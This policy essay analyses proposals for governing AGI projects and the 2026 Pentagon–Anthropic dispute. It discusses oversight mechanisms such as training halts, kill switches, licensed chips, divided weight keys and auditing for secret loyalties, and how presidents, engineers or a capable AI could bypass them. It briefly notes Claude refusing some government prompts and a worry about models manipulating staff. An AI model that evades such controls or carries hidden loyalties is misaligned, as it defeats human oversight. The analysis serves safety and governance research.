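The board would consist of civilians who understand the dangers of advanced AI. Technical teams would have to persuade the board that a model was safe at several points: before and after pre-training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

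Hastings-Woodhouse modeled the AGI board's appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The nuclear safety board can only make recommendations, which the department must answer but may reject. She wanted the AGI board's decisions to be binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactors.

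If approval takes four votes out of five, the president's party can't approve a new model by itself, because the party limit allows it only three seats. But if approval takes two-thirds of the members in office, the president could dismiss the two members from outside his party, leave their seats empty, and get approval from two of the remaining three. Congress would therefore need to specify the number of votes, not just the proportion.

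Dismissals are a realistic worry. The law allows a president to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had acted without cause and contrary to law.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, suggested that removing people from a central project's top jobs could require the legislature's approval. This would face a serious legal obstacle in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent for the president to remove a postmaster (*Myers v. United States*, 1926). Congress might do better to use its control of funding, for example by forbidding the project to spend anything on training while a seat on the board is empty.

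The board's remit is a bigger problem. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted to confine it as far as possible to technical safety, partly to stop the board from becoming too powerful, and to leave decisions about how to use AI strategically to others. A model that reliably carried out a president's illegal orders could therefore pass every test. The board would be a much better check on a president if it also had to confirm that the model's instructions did not put any official above the law.

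### Stopping and restarting

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run. She compared this to Toyota's factories, where any line worker can pull a cord to stop production. A single designated officer would carry out the halt, and would avoid contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the teams found the concern credible, the board and a senior official would hear about it within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume.

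She acknowledged that a spy or saboteur could abuse this power. A more cautious version would let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to consider quickly. She preferred an immediate halt because nobody can yet rule out a loss of control that unfolds within hours.

The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis, but only through the same officer, because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks.

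Many people could stop training, but only the board could restart it after a serious dispute. This is a good way to restrain a president, who could halt a run but could not lawfully order it to continue over the board's objection. However, pausing training doesn't affect existing models, so officials could keep using last year's model to spy on the president's opponents.

Nothing physical would prevent the president from replacing the officer with someone who would restart the run. Chips that need a licence to operate, or that refuse to perform forbidden computations, might help, although Hastings-Woodhouse proposed them for checking compliance with treaties. RAND thought such chips might take several years to develop and deploy, while supporters of a more flexible version estimated that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months. Congress could give the board the licence keys for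 the project's own chips, so that an unapproved run would not start. The president's engineers would still have the chips, though, and a very capable AI might help them bypass the licence check.

### Dissent channels, auditors and whistleblowers

Some government agencies have channels that let employees object to a policy, but often leaders only have to read the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a process that would settle the disagreement, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews each case, and the objector can appeal. In the AGI project, the panel might come from the audit team, and a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

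This suits disputes that experts can settle with evidence, such as whether a test was adequate. It is much less suited to disputes about the president's orders, because the panel would work for the same project.

Someone who reported concerns outside the project would need legal protection. The government's Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether existing law protects employees who use dissent channels. Contractors are protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but that danger may be hard to prove for a system that has not yet done harm. Hastings-Woodhouse cited a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely, which would help people who warn about accidents. To address abuses of power, Congress would also need to protect people who reveal that the AI has instructions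 to serve one official, and name someone outside the executive branch who could lawfully see their classified evidence.

She also suggested a special inspector general for the project, like the one that monitored spending in Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records and take complaints from whistleblowers, and the Defense Department inspector general's reports to Congress become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. But inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

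The Government Accountability Office is safer from this kind of pressure, since it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head on his own. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that it had enough expertise to check an AGI project's safety work. Congress could hire experts for the office, which may be more useful than creating a new watchdog inside the project.

Davidson and colleagues wanted AI systems to alert independent people if anyone asked for help with a coup. A system could do this even after AI had replaced the employees who might have objected. But the people who train it could remove the instruction, so outsiders would have to check that it was still there.

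### Coup-proofing a central project

Davidson and colleagues listed what a central project should include if a government decided it needed one. They preferred a public-private partnership to nationalisation. Congressional committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project. Formal rules would forbid using its AI for personal or party advantage, and no official could make the most important decisions alone.

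The proposals also set different access rules for different AI abilities. AI that gives good strategic advice would usually be available to the public, or at least to all political parties. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Only a limited number of people could use AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies would oversee it. Orders to military AI would pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

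Davidson and his co-authors accepted that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thought they would still help because some are hard for one person to remove. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service, for example, and other powerful people would resist losing their say in decisions.

The point about terms of service is weak for a national project because the government may be both the supplier and the customer. A partnership with a private company would preserve some independence, since the company could refuse to change the contract. But if the government is its main customer and controls its chip supply, refusing could ruin the company.

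Their better argument is that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. A president might not be planning a coup until an AI with no restrictions told him it was the best way to achieve his goals and offered a plan with plausible deniability. Without access to such a system, he might never seriously consider it. The safeguards need to be in place before the AI is capable enough to help, but they don't need to withstand a determined attack.

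### Limiting the project to pre-training

Davidson and colleagues returned to the 2024 idea that other organisations could adapt and sell a central project's models. A stricter version would restrict the project to pre-training, checking models for catastrophic risks, and the further training needed for that work. More than five private companies would turn the models into products, test them for particular uses and sell them. The law would bar the project from doing anything else and the companies from pre-training larger models of their own.

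This would give the public much better access than a project that kept its models to itself. But the project would still get each model first, and it would be allowed to train AI agents to do AI research. Those agents may be the most powerful systems of all, and with them the project could turn even a three-month delay for safety tests into a very large lead over the companies. An official who wanted exclusive access could find reasons to extend the tests.

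A lot depends on whether the companies receive the weights. If they do, a president can't quickly cut off their access, and their researchers can search the model for secret loyalties, but the weights can also be stolen from more places. If the companies only use the model over a network, the project can withdraw access in a crisis, when the public would need the model most.

The companies would also all be selling versions of the same base model. If that model had a secret loyalty that their further training didn't remove, every company's product would have it. Davidson et al. made a similar point about military suppliers that all rely on one AI project.

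### Seven ways to fail

Checks on the leaders won't satisfy people who think a central project would probably fail for other reasons. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, considered an American project that races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. They work at MIRI, and would prefer its proposed off-switch. They listed seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order they might happen:

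1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The race leads to war or sabotage.
4. Chips or software hold back progress.
5. The AI is misaligned.
6. Superintelligence doesn't provide a decisive advantage.
7. Governance fails, for example through an authoritarian power grab.

The project would have to avoid all seven dangers to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all seven would then be 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. Completely preventing governance failure would raise this only to 53 per cent. Someone who agrees with Barnett and Scher about the other dangers therefore has little reason to support a project just because it is coup-proof.

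Their last category covers not only a power grab but also the opposite mistakes of failing to use superintelligence for fear of abuse and being unable to take necessary but unpopular steps to make the world safe. Strong checks make a power grab less likely but these mistakes more likely. Putting governance last could also mislead, since a president could capture the project at the start by choosing its leaders and writing its instructions.

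Barnett and Scher rated the risk of locking in something terrible, such as a permanent dictatorship, as high for a national project and medium for lightly regulated companies. But they thought it unclear whether having several companies would spread power more evenly overall. They left enforcement as a research question, suggesting whistleblowers and outside verification as ways to make a project keep its commitments. They noted that if a project ought to stop, its leaders might have to give up power, but did not say how to make them do it.

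### Votes and kill switches for other countries

Hausenloy and colleagues did not say how members of the consortium they proposed in 2023 would vote. The philosopher Will MacAskill proposed much more specific rules in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. His model was Intelsat, the organisation countries created to run the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, members' votes depended on how much they used the system, and an American company, COMSAT, managed it for its first 15 years.

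In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argued that several governments should share control, because a government is unlikely to restrain its own project, but the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. They favoured a coalition of democracies, and cited a survey in which 31 per cent of people in the likeliest member countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. That is lower than the 64 per cent across 24 countries, but still concerning.

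The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill left Taiwan out of this group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban any training run of more than 10^27 operations unless the project had approved it. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

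The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that followed the rules would share 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, including which company builds AGI, when to deploy a model, and what limits to place on the AI's instructions. Those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

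The two-thirds rule may not stop the United States from making every major decision alone. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and their shares did not count in the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. The version in MacAskill's summary would prevent this because it also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (2026) omits that condition.

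Enforcing the agreement is also a major decision, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could block enforcement against itself.

MacAskill therefore also relied on physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six founders.

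These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project. But dividing the key protects the weights only while nobody is using them, because a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it. A government that seized a data centre in Virginia while the model was running might be able to copy the weights. The kill switches might also fail if American engineers disconnected them first. MacAskill thought the United States might refuse the switches, and mentioned an alternative in which each founder owned some of the chips and could destroy its own. In that case, a president who broke the agreement could keep the American share of the chips.

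He was tentative about the whole plan and had become more doubtful since first writing it, because he thought an explosion in AI progress might be milder than he had feared and that companies might solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. He also proposed that the arrangement be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That would avoid fixing the rules too early, but it would mean renegotiating them when the project was far more powerful and whoever controlled it had much less reason to compromise.

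### Selling shares to the world

Other countries could also gain influence over AGI by buying shares in the companies that build it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to invest in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalise them or force out foreign shareholders. He thought the current system was already fairly close to this model, and that existing property law might be more reliable than new institutions designed for AGI.

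In his single-company example, foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The company would put some of its data centres abroad, where the host countries could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

Bostrom argued that global share ownership would distribute AGI's benefits more fairly than a nationalised American project. He compared the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they shared all the benefits equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which is slightly more equal.

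This comparison is more about money than control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000, and founders might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If those made up 1 per cent of all shares and the rest carried one vote each, their owners would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by everyone else, or about 91 per cent of the total. Bostrom stressed that the numbers were only illustrative and that voting rights should be widely spread, but millions of people could own shares in a company that a few founders control.

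His promises against nationalisation would also be hard to keep. One Congress generally can't stop a later one from changing the law. The Constitution would require compensation, which might make a takeover very expensive, but a president could use the Defense Production Act to direct the company's work without taking its shares.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Who can veto | Who can see inside | Who has the best AI | What enforces it |
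|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | The board, on training and research use; staff and the president can halt training | The board, auditors and some executive officials | The project and officials it chooses | An act of Congress |
| Coup-proofing by Davidson and colleagues | Several senior officials or Congress, on the biggest decisions | Congressional committees, courts, auditors and ideally allies | Several branches of government, with some abilities open to the public | Laws, contracts and people who would lose power |
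| Pre-training project | Not specified | Monitors, not specified | The project first, then more than five companies | A ban on other activities |
| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | The United States; on major decisions, also a large enough group of other members | Member governments | Members, with restricted access for others | Kill switches, divided keys and data centres abroad |
| Bostrom's open investment | The host government, and shareholders with enough votes | Regulators and the company's board | The company, then its customers | Property law, courts and the cost of compensation |

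### Would foreign partners or shareholders protect Americans?

Foreign partners would have good reason to oppose an AI that obeyed only the American president, because he could use it against them too. With half the computing power abroad, he also couldn't control all of it. If the president joined the project by treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and senators could demand rules about how the government uses the AI at home. He might avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead.

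But the partners would care mostly about their own safety and their share of the benefits. NATO was supposed to defend democracy, yet Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greece stayed in after its army seized power in 1967. MacAskill's draft promises outside countries that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, but it isn't clear that any promise protects American citizens from their own government. The president's administration would also cast the American votes, so the United States' 52 per cent share wouldn't give Congress any say.

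A kill switch is also too blunt for most domestic abuses. British or Japanese leaders might use it if American troops seized a data centre, but they would be much less likely to destroy an investment worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the president ordered tax audits of his opponents.

The one close precedent is discouraging. Davidson and colleagues cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which set up a joint committee of the United States, Britain and Canada to oversee work on the atomic bomb. The agreement also required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else. Congress ended most of the sharing with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. The United States no longer needed British help, and Britain had no way to enforce the agreement.

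Shareholders are even less likely to defend American democracy for its own sake. Many would accept a president who seized power as long as they kept receiving dividends, and some foreign investors would be authoritarian governments. Bostrom's plan might still help Americans, mainly because the developer would stay separate from the government that regulates it.

That separation would be weaker if there were only one company. Bostrom's single company might depend on the government for subsidies, rules that hold back its competitors and exemption from antitrust law. A president could threaten to withdraw any of these without changing who owns the company's shares. With several companies, he would have to pressure all of them.

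## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the nationalisation debate of 2026

In February 2026 the Trump administration tried to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, drop its limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused and went to court. The dispute tested the claim that independent companies can resist a president, and it revived a debate about nationalising AI that had been mostly theoretical since Aschenbrenner's forecast.

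### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two cases, recounted this history in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

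The bans were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms, so it had to trust the department to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

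Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted, however, that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and offered to help improve them. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

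The surveillance ban matters more for the concentration of power than the ban on autonomous weapons. Engineers may one day make such weapons reliable enough to satisfy Amodei, but better AI only makes surveillance more powerful. A promise to act lawfully also gives little protection where the law has gaps, and the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret the law.

The department also had a serious argument. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. No commander would want to depend on such a call. But a fixed ban on two uses gives a company no say over other operations, and a customer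 who dislikes the ban can choose another supplier.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

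Amodei refused on February 26 and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The contradiction was slightly weaker than he suggested, because a military can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust, and Michael told CNBC in March that the department had realised it was "dependent on this one provider". Still, distrusting a supplier is a reason to replace it rather than force it to keep working.

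More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

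OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines. But according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Hegseth can change department policy, so the Pentagon could loosen part of this limit itself.

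Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Government lawyers later gave up the broadest part of Hegseth's announcement. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then the announcement had led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner to switch to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

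### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the second designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

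Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one. Lin's order and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* show how far apart the rulings are:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
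| **Whose interference counts as a risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **The government's procedural failures** | Denied Anthropic due process | Harmless |
| **Result** | Permanent injunction against the government | The exclusion from defence contracts stands |

The courts also weighed the same evidence differently. Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that the health agency had used the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. The appeals court thought these incidents made it reasonable to fear that Claude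 would refuse to cooperate in combat, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The appeals court answered that how Anthropic trains Claude could still constrain military operations.

That reasoning could discourage one of the main remedies for AI-enabled coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted military AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gave them. The appeals court's reading would let the department exclude a model because its training might make it refuse, even if its developer meant no harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the power may now extend to American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. A judge might well treat a model that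 refused only illegal orders differently. But it would be hard to prove that a model never refuses lawful orders, so a company that wants defence contracts has a reason to train its model to refuse as little as possible.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

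As of November 20, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of defence contracts, while the California injunction protected much of Anthropic's other government business. Michael said on television that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two bans in Lin's account. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

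### Nationalisation returns to the debate

Soon after OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Futurism reported that he also called this unlikely "on the current trajectory". The remark shows that the head of a leading AI company takes the idea seriously, but it is a weak argument for a national project because he did not say who would control one or how.

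Alex Karp runs Palantir, a data software company whose business depends on working with the Pentagon. He predicted at a conference of technology investors that companies would provoke a political backlash and bring nationalisation on themselves if they expected to eliminate white-collar jobs and also refused to help the armed forces. The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the Anthropic dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. So far the government has tried to remove Anthropic from federal work rather than take it over.

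By July the debate had moved on to ownership. Discussing the reported talks about giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, Kalash thought AI companies might welcome a small public stake as "political insurance". It could hurt them less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. But it would make the company and the government less independent of each other, which was one of Hadshar and Davidson's worries about a central project.

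On October 30 the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to seize the AI companies outright. After readers mistook his column for a call to bail them out, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy billionaires, and wants the American left to become comfortable with taking industries from their owners. He proposed using the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies.

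The Act is a poor tool for this because it no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution rules out seizure without payment. The Act's powers also belong to the president, so a seizure under it would put the companies under the same administration that had just punished Anthropic for its criticism. Ackerman objects that AI is "embedding itself within the Security State", and such a seizure would probably embed it further. Meaningful public control would need a new law setting out who runs the companies and who can remove those people.

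### What Washington has set up

The government had created three new AI initiatives by late 2026, but each leaves the companies to decide separately which frontier models to train, so none of them is a national AGI project.

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's science programme, comes closest to a national AGI project because it involves the government in building AI. The order that created it requires the department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform and to train its own models. The department has also made agreements with two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A later president could build an AGI project from this programme, since the department already has secure sites, large computers and experience with nuclear secrets. But the mission does not give the department control over its partners' own models.

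The companies' position as partners is not very secure. After Trump's order in February, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, in which the companies promise to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). An outside auditor could help expose secret loyalties in a company's models if the company let the auditor look for them. The accord does not stop the government from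 demanding models without safeguards.

Trump announced the third initiative, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as an AI research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will review how agencies learn about AI breaches and recommend how to respond better under existing powers. It has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do.

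The force could still matter a lot, because "existing powers" include the Defense Production Act if Congress renews it. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is also the usual argument for a national project. The force's membership is worrying too. Michael wrote the memo that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, and Ferguson's agency enforces competition and consumer law against AI companies. Kalash had warned that the government could not credibly be both a company's customer and its competition authority unless it kept the two roles strictly separate. The force puts officials from both roles on one panel, which reports to the president and his chief of staff and has no member from Congress.

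### Did the critics predict this?

The dispute resembles Davidson's 2025 example of a president who presents control of military AI as ordinary command of the armed forces. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The two disputed uses are also among the most useful for a coup, since one would help a president watch his opponents and the other would reduce his need for soldiers.

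Amodei had expressed a similar fear in a January essay, calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". But he was a party to the dispute, and his company benefits from a reputation for caution.

Lin's account contains no evidence that the department planned to use Claude against the president's opponents. The department asked only for lawful uses, and many armed forces would resist a supplier who tried to limit them. The government's reaction is better evidence for the critics. Amodei had offered to help move the department to another supplier, so Hegseth could have ended the contract. Instead, he used a law that Congress had written to stop hostile powers from sabotaging military systems, and also tried to cut Anthropic off from private companies.

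Lin found that he did this to make an example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about his motive for the designation it reviewed. Even by that court's account, an administration used a power normally reserved for foreign threats against an American company that refused its terms. That is nearly enough to support the critics' argument, which depends on what a president can do to people who might refuse him, not on whether this president wants to be a dictator.

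### What the companies and courts protected

Anthropic could resist because it was a separate organisation with its own money, lawyers and right to speak. It published its reasons before the deadline, sued ten days after Trump's order, and won its first injunction 17 days later. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported it in court, arguing that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could cause "catastrophic misuse".

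In a government-run project, the same demand would have been an order from one official to another. The president could have classified it, and the public might never have heard about it. Researchers on the federal payroll would also have had a weaker legal case, because courts give the government more freedom to restrict its own employees' speech. The government asked Lin to apply a version of the more lenient test for employees to Anthropic as a contractor. She decided it did not apply because the government had used its power over the public, not just its rights as a customer. She thought Anthropic would have won under either test.

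Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, which had unusual abilities in cybersecurity, and senior White House officials were soon discussing how to work with the company. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the administration's AI plan, told Reason that Trump only fights people who can't hit back. If he is right, having one of the best models gave Anthropic some protection, and a weaker company would have been much easier to punish.

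The courts protected Anthropic more than they protected the public from the two uses it had refused. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and OpenAI had already agreed to let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes". The department lost access to Anthropic's models for a time, but it didn't have to accept a ban on either use.

### Finding one company that says yes

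A president who wants AI without restrictions needs only one company to supply it. Suppose there are four suitable suppliers, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing a demand. The chance that all four refuse is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent, so the president will almost certainly get what he wants. The chance that at least one refuses is about 94 per cent, so the public will probably hear about the demand. A single private company would have a 50 per cent chance of refusing, so it would be more likely than four companies to block the demand but less likely to alert the public. A project run by officials whom the president can dismiss might have only a 5 per cent chance of refusing, which would make it worse than either arrangement on both counts.

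Other companies saw what happened to Anthropic, and trade associations representing government contractors told the court that their members feared the same treatment. In an invented example, if fear reduced each of four companies' chance of refusing from 50 to 20 per cent, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one refused would fall from 94 to about 59 per cent. Real refusals would not be independent, but punishing one company can still weaken the warning that refusals by the others would provide, even if the punished company later wins in court.

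The dispute weakens only part of the case for keeping several companies. It is now hard to argue that competition will keep unrestricted AI out of a president's hands, and Davidson had already doubted that it would. The dispute is much weaker evidence on whether rivals can detect secret loyalties in each other's models, or whether competition gives the public better access to advanced AI. A central project would put those benefits at risk without giving anyone outside the executive a better chance of refusing a president unrestricted AI.

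Congress could restrict the two disputed uses more effectively than any number of companies could. If it banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI and set limits on autonomous weapons, the department could not avoid the rules by changing suppliers, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would not cover uses that broke them. The law would work only if the department obeyed it, and someone outside the department would need to see enough of what its AI was doing to check.
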